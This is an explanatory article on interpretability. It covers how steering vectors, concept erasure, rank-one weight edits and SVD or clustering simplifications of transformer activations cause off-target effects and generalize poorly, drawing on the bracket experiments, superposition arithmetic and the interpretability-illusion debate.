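# Why interventions designed on a simplified picture of a model have off-target effects

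## What a simplified picture of a model is, and how interventions are built from it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. To do this it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can change its behaviour without retraining it by altering those numbers or the weights that produce them. They may add a vector that makes answers more concise, remove the information a classifier could use to tell a person's gender, or rewrite a few weights so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Nobody can work out such a change from all of the network's billions of weights, so researchers use a simplified picture, which is an approximation that keeps only a few directions, clusters or components and that they fit on a limited set of inputs. They then apply the change to the real model, where everything the picture left out still affects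 the output. An off-target effect is a change to a fact, a behaviour or the response to an input that the researchers did not mean to alter.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each token gets a vector, and a stack of layers updates the vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

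Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stack as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

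$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get the same outputs, which is why researchers look for directions in it and not for single meaningful entries.

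Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It has two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

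$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ expands the activation into a much larger space, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero in the simplest case, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Weight-editing methods treat $W_2$ as a kind of lookup table, in which the input vector is the key and the output vector is the value. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.

### Top directions, clusters, single concepts

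A researcher who wants to know what an attention head responds to has to interpret thousands of vectors, each with dozens or hundreds of entries. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tried two common ways of simplifying these vectors. They trained small transformers on nested brackets and on computer code, then applied both methods to the head's key and query vectors from 1,000 training sequences.

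Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions for a set of vectors and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. Keeping the top $k$ means replacing every vector $x$ by its projection $V_k V_k^\top x$, where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ directions. This discards the part of $x$ perpendicular to all of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average vector from each vector.

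The other method, k-means clustering, sorts the vectors into $k$ groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group. This removes all differences within a group, so the head's behaviour can be written as a table of which query groups attend to which key groups. Friedman and colleagues then ran the rest of the model on the simplified vectors from each method, which gave them proxy models whose predictions they could compare with the original's.

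A third simplification starts from a concept that the researcher names in advance and assigns it one direction. The assumption behind it is the linear representation hypothesis, by which an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

with $f_i(x)$ the strength of concept $i$ on input $x$. If this holds, projecting the activation on $w_i$ measures the concept and adding a multiple of $w_i$ strengthens it. To find the direction, one can train a linear probe (a linear classifier that reads the concept from activations) or subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts work this way, from a weak one, on which some do. The evidence favours the weak one. Steering along single directions often succeeds, but researchers have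 also found features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and computations that depend on nonlinear transformations. Nor does a direction that works have to be the whole story. A vector that switches a model's refusals on and off may be one of several structures that carry refusal.

### Three interventions

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers fit on contrasting prompts and add to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the simplest of the usual methods subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, while a more common one averages the difference over many pairs, at one layer and at the last token. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) build their vector from prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress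 it, then multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at every token position.

Concept erasure transforms activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. The method in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, computes such a transformation from a sample of activations labeled for the concept, using only the average activation, the covariance of the activations, and their covariance with the labels. The transformation gives every class the same average activation, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on that sample. Among all transformations of this type, it changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. Researchers insert it at one layer, or at every layer in turn.

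A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column vector and one row vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used such edits to replace single facts, treating $W_2$ in a middle layer as a linear memory that maps subjects to their properties. They computed a key for the subject by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name, and fit a value that makes the model output the new fact. They estimated what the other keys look like from a sample of Wikipedia text. The model then uses the edited $W_2$ on every text it processes, whether or not the text concerns the subject.

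### Efficacy, generalization, specificity

Three measures describe how well an intervention works. Efficacy is how often it produces the intended change on the inputs it was built for. Generalization is how far that change carries over to inputs that weren't used to find the intervention. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is how well the intervention preserves what should stay the same. Meng and colleagues measured all three with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. They define efficacy as the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They test generalization with rephrased prompts and specificity with prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is still correct.

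An intervention can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on another. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on each new statement. Efficacy was 100% and generalization 87.9%, but the model preferred the correct answer for only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects, down from 78.1% before any edit. On another test set, which draws its specificity questions from unrelated facts, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. A specificity score therefore depends heavily on which inputs the tester includes, and the damage tends to fall on inputs close to the target.

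Off-target effects come in two kinds. In the first, the intended change appears on the wrong inputs. When Meng and colleagues used two earlier editing methods to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL also began to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. In the second, a different behaviour changes. Ong and colleagues cite the finding that steering a model to be more concise can make it seem less expert. A tester can catch the Millikan error by asking the same question about other people, but this would not reveal the loss of apparent expertise. To detect that, the tester has to score the steered answers on qualities that nobody tried to change.

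### Superposition, with numbers

A model probably doesn't have enough dimensions to store every concept along its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If it did, adding one concept would leave linear readings of the rest unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. The directions then have to overlap, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This arrangement helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Researchers can observe it directly in small trained networks, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models.

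Take two feature directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between them, and an activation $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$. A linear readout of the second feature takes the inner product with $w_2$:

$$w_2^\top h = f_2 + 0.3\, f_1.$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the two terms signal and cross-talk. Suppose $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 1$, so that the readout is 1. Steering by adding 10 units along $w_1$ raises the readout by $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, to 4, although $f_2$ is still 1. Someone using a picture that contains only $w_1$ would not predict this rise.

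The model could instead read $f_2$ with $(w_2 - 0.3\,w_1)/0.91$, which returns exactly $f_2$ however much of $w_1$ one adds. With two features in two dimensions, such a correction always exists as long as their directions are not parallel. With more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove the cross-talk for all of them at once. A nonlinear readout can also help by ignoring small values. If features usually have sizes around 1, a cut-off at 0.5 removes the usual cross-talk of 0.3. It does not remove a cross-talk of 3, so a large intervention can get past a cut-off that works well on ordinary text.

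### Four sources of error

A simplified picture can fail to match the model because it leaves out directions that matter, the inputs used to fit it are unrepresentative, features overlap, or later layers respond in ways it omits.

Methods such as SVD and PCA drop low-variance components on the assumption that they matter little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network for which this assumption is false. The network learned to classify inputs by two properties, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear, and it classified new inputs perfectly by both. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. The order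 of learning explains part of this gap, since training the hard property first narrowed it.

Unrepresentative fitting inputs do their damage even when no direction is too weak to see. Friedman and colleagues point out that PCA describes a model's activations on a particular collection of texts, and so depends on the texts as well as on the model. The same is true of steering vectors. In the additive picture, a difference of averages equals

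$$\sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\right) w_i,$$

a sum over every feature whose average differs between the two sets of prompts. If the polite examples also happen to be longer, the politeness vector contains some length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about finite contrastive data in general: other factors that co-occur with the target can contaminate the direction.

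More varied prompts would help with that, but not with features that overlap inside the model. Crowding alone forces very little overlap. For $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$, which is only 0.015 for 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 in a space that large suggests a further cause. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data, as "rock", "paper" and "scissors" are as moves in one game. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) hypothesizes that forcing related features to be orthogonal, a common repair, may distort the concepts. If so, some off-target effects can't be removed without changing the concept that the direction represents.

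Overlap also leaves most side effects unexplained. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of dozens of behaviours changed the others, and the similarity between steering directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation. Later parts of the model also respond to an intervention. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers and left behaviour unchanged, while steering across a range of layers affected the output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads and found that later components partly compensated for the loss, though the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

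Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is present all along. In four models that judged statements true or false, they located one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict and turned that signal down in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line,

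$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a slope reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components they could test. For 52 of these the slope was negative: they push against the signal in the untouched model, and the push weakens as the signal does. The other 16 reinforce it. Ahmad and colleagues picked the components for their visible link to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The straight line has limits too. Past $\lambda = -1$ the response levels off, and steering with a large multiplier pushes activations into that range.

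## Why a simplification that fits familiar inputs can fail on new ones

Friedman and colleagues found that their proxy models could match the original model's predictions almost perfectly on familiar inputs but fail on new ones that the original handled well. They used artificial and restricted tasks so they could define exactly what made an input new.

### The bracket experiment

Friedman and colleagues' main task was to predict closing brackets. In a string such as `([]{})`, each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open there. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most 10. They scored predictions only for closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

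Each test set contained 20,000 strings that differed from the training strings in a controlled way. The structure of a string is its sequence of openings and closings, ignoring bracket type, so `([])[]` and `{()}{}` have the same structure.

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Only the bracket types | Perfect |
| Unseen structure | The sequence of openings and closings | Nearly perfect |
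| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

The trained models seem to solve the task in two steps. Attention in the first layer computes the depth at each position, and attention in the second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the matching depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second step, applying SVD or k-means to the 32-dimensional key and query vectors of the second-layer attention head.

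They compared each simplified model with its original in two ways. One measure was the share of cases in which both made the same prediction. The other was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention patterns $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero when the two patterns are identical. It can reveal a shift in attention that is too small to change the prediction.

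With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures, agreement fell considerably, although the original was still almost always right. Clustering produced the same pattern. Someone who judged the original by either simplification would have underestimated how well it generalizes.

On unseen structures, the simplified models tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even depths, and the errors suggest that the simplifications kept this distinction but blurred the exact depth. On the deeper strings, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded.

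### A simplification that needs no data

Friedman and colleagues also tried one-hot attention, which gives all of a head's attention to the highest-scoring key. This rule is fixed and not fitted to any inputs, so the choice of inputs cannot bias it. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test set except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate.

On deeply nested strings, the original model sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also attends to other brackets, which can make its prediction wrong. One-hot attention removes the attention to other brackets, so a researcher relying on it would expect fewer failures than the model really has. Simplifications fitted to data can lead to the opposite mistake. One-hot attention avoids one source of error because it isn't fitted to data, but it can still be wrong about new inputs.

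### Computer code

The code models were larger, with four layers of four heads each. They learned to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Predictions matched more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The difference was statistically significant no matter how many directions the researchers kept.

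The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of predictions. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for whitespace and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. One head stood out on these repeated names. With 16 of its 64 dimensions left, agreement was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. It appears to be an induction head, which finds where the current text appeared earlier and helps the model copy what came next.

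Java functions with deeper nesting showed no gap, even though depth had caused trouble in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the context in human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket, so damage to one head matters less. They also found no gap in models that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. These models had to combine the verb "jump" with phrases they had seen only with other verbs, and the simplified versions were as faithful here as on familiar instructions. Earlier work had found that such models represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would already cover it. A small gap returned when the new examples were longer than those in training. So a new input is a problem for a simplification only when the model's answer depends on something the simplification removed.

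### Missing variation and weak features

Friedman and colleagues propose two explanations for why a simplification can fail on new inputs. The inputs used to fit it may lack the relevant variation, as when no training string is deeper than 10. Or the inputs may contain that variation, but the feature that matters accounts for so little of the activations' variance that SVD and clustering leave it out.

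A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose that moving an activation a distance $\delta$ along some direction changes the model's output by $\tfrac12 s\,\delta^2$, where $s$ is the output's sensitivity to that direction. Dropping the direction moves each activation by its own deviation from the average, so the average cost is

$$\tfrac12\, s\, v,$$

where $v$ is the variance along the direction. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, likewise defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. PCA ranks directions by $v$ alone. Here are three invented directions, with a rule that keeps any direction whose variance is above 1:

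| Direction | Variance, familiar → new | Sensitivity, familiar → new | Cost of dropping, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies widely everywhere | 9 → 9 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Varies only on new inputs | 0.01 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 0.005 → 2 |
| Weak, but needed on new inputs | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 4 | 0.005 → 0.5 |

A fit on familiar inputs keeps only the widely varying direction, and dropping the other two seems to make almost no difference. If the researcher refits on an equal mix of familiar and new inputs, the variance of the direction that varies only on new inputs rises to about 2, so the rule now keeps it. The weak direction still has a variance of 0.25, and the rule would drop it however much data of either kind the researcher added. To keep it, the researcher would have to measure sensitivity as well as variance, or keep more directions. Weight-editing methods that treat low-variance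 key directions as safe to change run the same risk.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated the weak-feature problem in the small network mentioned earlier, which had learned one easy and one hard feature. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were switched on. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Missing variation could not be the cause, because both features varied independently in the data. They suggest that the same thing may have happened to Friedman and colleagues' models, if the harder test sets depended on more complex features.

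Variance also affects how large a push is needed to change a feature. Lampinen and colleagues built a steering vector for each feature and found that reversing the hard feature took a much smaller push than reversing the easy one. Each vector left the other feature unchanged, except when the push along the hard direction was extremely large. A weak feature, such as the hard one, is therefore easy to flip with a vector that points along it, but in this network the strong feature's vector did not point along the weak feature.

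### Tests on larger models

Variance is a poor guide to what affects the output in some real language models but not others. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, measuring damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the final layer of GPT-2's smallest version, two directions carry 90% of the variance, and removing the variation along them did no harm. Keeping only the 32 directions that carry 99% of the variance raised perplexity from 29 to 269. In steering tests, pushes of equal length changed the output by 0.12 on the KL measure along the highest-variance directions, 0.56 along random ones, and 6.0 along directions Quemy had chosen for their influence on the output.

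GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, ranking directions by variance worked about as well as ranking them by their effect on the output. But all six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, and rare words accounted for much of this. When Quemy compressed GPT-2's activations, the typical prediction of a common word survived with 8 numbers, while that of a rare word needed more than 128. A calculation from average variance and sensitivity, like the one above, gave about 128 dimensions as enough to bring GPT-2 within 15% of its normal perplexity, but it needed 384 to 512. Quemy attributes the gap to rare words, which barely affect an average but are predicted much less well when their directions are removed.

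Work on compression tests more directly how much the fitting inputs matter. Some methods shrink a model by replacing each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, using sample text to decide which components to keep. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, compressed the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model using various collections of text and tested the compressed versions on each collection. Performance dropped consistently when the test collection differed from the fitting one, and it dropped most when the fitting text was specialized, such as mathematics questions. The most important components were much the same for every collection, but the less important ones differed. Even within one collection, the compressed model did far worse on a few passages that the original handled normally.

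*FLRC* (2025) shows how much fitting a compression method on better-chosen text can reduce the damage to the model. It reports the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B after 10% compression with an existing method, SVD-LLM, fitted either on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) or on general web text (C4).

| Test text | Uncompressed | Fitted on WikiText-2 | Fitted on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 7.81 | 14.72 | 38.01 |
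| C4 | 11.33 | 48.03 | 29.63 |

Switching to matching text removes about three quarters of the damage on WikiText-2 and half on C4. The rest comes from keeping too few components, regardless of which text is used.

Other results suggest that keys and queries, the vectors that Friedman and colleagues simplified, are fairly robust in large models. *TriAttention* (2026) compresses a model's stored keys using statistics of its queries and keys. The model scored 46.7% when these statistics came from chat transcripts and 46.2% when they came from the HTML of Google's home page. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear map fitted on psychology text replaced some of the keys and preserved about 92% of the original accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Values were more fragile than keys, since reconstructing half of them lowered mathematics scores by 4.3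 points, compared with 2.0 for half of the keys. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026) used 32,768 tokens of educational web text to choose which query and key dimensions to keep. Models that kept 75% of the stored keys and values needed little or no retraining, but those that kept 50% needed retraining to recover much of their performance.

These findings are compatible with the generalization gaps. Tenison and colleagues removed a quarter of the dimensions in their milder setting, whereas Friedman and colleagues removed three quarters in the code models and up to seven eighths in the bracket models. Average benchmark accuracy can also stay level while individual predictions change, and a failure confined to one head and one kind of token, like the failure on repeated names, would hardly affect it.

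Sparse autoencoders simplify a model by approximating each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands. On unfamiliar text, the directions along which activations are largest rotate away from those the dictionary covers. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that the avoidable part of the resulting error grows roughly with the square of this mismatch. They then adjusted the dictionary using about 2,000 activations from the new text. Before the adjustment, replacing GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions changed its prediction loss by 0.041 on prompts designed to provoke false answers. The adjustment reduced this change to 0.002. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the change only from 0.065 to 0.060.

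In a control test to separate the effects of data and variance, the researchers took a related type of dictionary in GPT-2 and rotated it to match the highest-variance directions of the new activations, changing nothing else. The mismatch disappeared, but a score for how much the model's output depended on the dictionary's highest-ranked features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the individual directions.

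### An edit attached to a cluster centre

Friedman and colleagues replaced parts of small transformers and compared predictions. They did not edit any model, so extending their results to interventions is an inference. The reasoning is that if a simplified picture represents two inputs as the same, an edit that relies on that picture to decide where it applies can't treat them differently.

Suppose a researcher wants to edit a model so that it gives the standard adult dose whenever someone asks about a medicine. The model's activations have three coordinates, for the topic, the length of the question, and whether the patient is an animal. The researcher runs k-means on activations from cooking questions and questions about medicine for people. It finds one centre at $(4, 0, 0)$ for medicine and one at $(-4, 0, 0)$ for cooking, and the researcher applies the edit to every input whose activation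 is nearer to the medicine centre. This works perfectly on the inputs used for fitting.

Then someone asks how much of a medicine to give a dog, and the activation is $(4, 0.5, 2)$. Its distance from the medicine centre is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.1$, and its distance from the cooking centre is about 8.3, so the edit applies and the model gives the dose for a human adult. If the edit replaces the activation with one stored vector, it erases the 2 that marked the patient as an animal, and later layers can't recover it from that activation. If the edit adds a vector instead, the 2 remains and later layers may still respond to it.

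More varied fitting inputs might prevent this, but they can fail if the model marks the relevant difference only weakly. Suppose half of the medicine questions concern animals and k-means uses three clusters. Splitting the medicine questions by patient reduces their average squared distance from the centre by 1. If their lengths are −0.5 or 0.5, splitting by length reduces it by only 0.25, so k-means separates the animal questions and the researcher can exempt them. If the model marks animals with 0.2 instead of 2, splitting by patient reduces the average squared distance by only 0.01. K-means then splits by length, and the animal questions share clusters with the human ones even though they are in the data.

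Another safeguard is to apply the edit only within a certain distance of the centre. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes an editor that does this. When the model makes a mistake, the editor stores the activation at one layer as a key, along with a replacement vector trained to produce the right answer. It uses the replacement whenever a later activation falls within the radius of its nearest key. If a new correction lands close to an existing key, the editor enlarges that key's radius when the two answers agree, and shrinks it and adds a second key when they differ. A larger starting radius makes edits generalize better but also interfere more with unrelated inputs. After 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model, its score on its original test questions had fallen only from 0.72 to 0.69.

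Those test questions came from a different data set than the corrections, so few of them were likely to fall near a key. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found across three models that prompts sharing most of their words with the edited prompt often lie closer to the edit than a true paraphrase does. An edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be nearer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". No radius works in such a case, because any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

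Their remedy is a small network that maps activations into a new space, trained to pull paraphrases towards the edit and push away irrelevant prompts with similar wording. It improved both generalization and specificity, but it too depends on the inputs it was trained on. In the new space, unseen paraphrases typically lay farther from the edit than the average training paraphrase, while unseen irrelevant prompts generally lay closer than even the nearest irrelevant prompt in training. Rizwan and colleagues had to add a margin to each radius to allow for unseen paraphrases.

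## Why a successful intervention does not show how the model normally works

Researchers often test a simplified picture of a model by making an edit based on it. For example, if they believe that the model stores a fact in a certain layer, they edit that layer and count a changed answer as evidence. But the same edit might have worked just as well in another layer, or it might have worked through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

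### Edits succeed where the fact does not seem to be

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where a model recalls a fact with where an edit to that fact works. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restores the original activations around a given layer and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then inserted a false answer with ROME, Meng and colleagues' rank-one method, trying nine layers one at a time. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

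If an edit's success depended on where the model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best on facts with high tracing scores at that layer. The correlation between tracing scores and rewrite scores, which measure how well an edit worked, was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

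These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's results varied little between layers. It averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so its failures there probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. The tracing scores could have explained much of the rest, but they never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link appeared in a task built to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a blurred subject. The tests covered short English prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

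Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

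The same pattern holds for behaviours. Earlier researchers had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because linear probes could best tell true answers from false ones there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the same kind of steering worked much worse on randomly chosen heads. But when they replaced the average-difference steering vectors with edits trained to favour true answers over false ones, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning the full model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

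### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which this can happen. Their argument concerns activation patching, where researchers run a model on input B while copying in part of its activation from input A. To copy only what lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, they replace B's activation with

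$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

The patch can change the output only if A and B differ along $v$ and later parts of the model respond to changes along $v$. A direction that the model uses for a feature meets both conditions, but the sum of two directions that each meet only one can also meet both. The first of these directions is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but nothing later in the model responds to it. The second is inactive, meaning that the output would respond to it but its value stays the same on ordinary inputs.

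Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output depends only on $h_2$. Input A gives $(2, 0)$ and input B gives $(-2, 0)$. Patching B along $h_1$ produces $(2, 0)$, which leaves the output as it was. Patching along $h_2$ does nothing, because both inputs have a zero there. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The inner products with $v$ are $\sqrt2$ for A and $-\sqrt2$ for B, so the patch adds $2\sqrt2\,v = (2, 2)$ and B's activation becomes

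$$(-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2).$$

The second coordinate now has a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, and the output changes. The patch has turned a difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the model's output, into a change in $h_2$.

Researchers often find $v$ by optimizing for the direction that best produces the desired output, and nothing in the optimization rules out the diagonal. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In the smallest GPT-2, $W_2$ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so the key can change in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the layer's output.

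Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in that model. Each test sentence mentions two people, then repeats one of the names and stops where the other belongs. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to contribute little. The researchers optimized one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream just after it, then patched each between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average drop in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A drop above 100% means that the model tends to give the wrong name a higher probability.

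| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The optimized direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that the three main reading heads don't read. Removing it barely changes the effect of the residual-stream direction, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so its success can't depend on anything the layer had learned.

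### The link to rank-one edits

Patching an MLP's key along $v$ changes the layer's output by $(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,W_2 v$. A rank-one edit that replaces $W_2$ with $W_2 + ab^\top$ changes the output by $(b^\top h)\,a$ for a key $h$. If $a$ equals the patch's change, then for any $b$ with $b^\top h_B = 1$, the edit changes the layer's output on B by the same amount as the patch. So wherever a patch can change a fact through an inactive route, a rank-one edit can too.

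Makelov and colleagues also approximated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with a single-direction intervention closely related to patching. The approximation was good in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This would explain why ROME succeeds in layers where tracing does not find the fact. They think it is a mistake to conclude from an edit's success that the layer had stored the fact, but they do not consider the edit itself defective, since its purpose is to change the model.

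### The reply

Makelov and colleagues call a direction that works in this way an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but disagree with calling the result an illusion. They argue that the test for an illusion, removing the disconnected part to see whether the effect survives, would also classify plainly correct explanations as illusions.

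They use a small network from Makelov and colleagues' own work. It takes a number $x$, computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$ again. The obvious explanation is that $h_3$ carries the number. Let B be 1 and A be 5. Patching along $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the direction of $h_3$ has a disconnected part of its own:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

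The first vector on the right has no effect on the output because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching with only the second vector gives 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the obvious explanation fails the test.

The diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the supposed illusion here, does better by the same arithmetic and keeps two fifths of its effect. These fractions assume that the remaining vector is used at its shortened length. The code of Makelov and colleagues rescales it to length 1, and then both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result worse for $h_3$. That is wrong for this network, but they are right on their main point, that neither version of the test distinguishes the good direction from the bad one.

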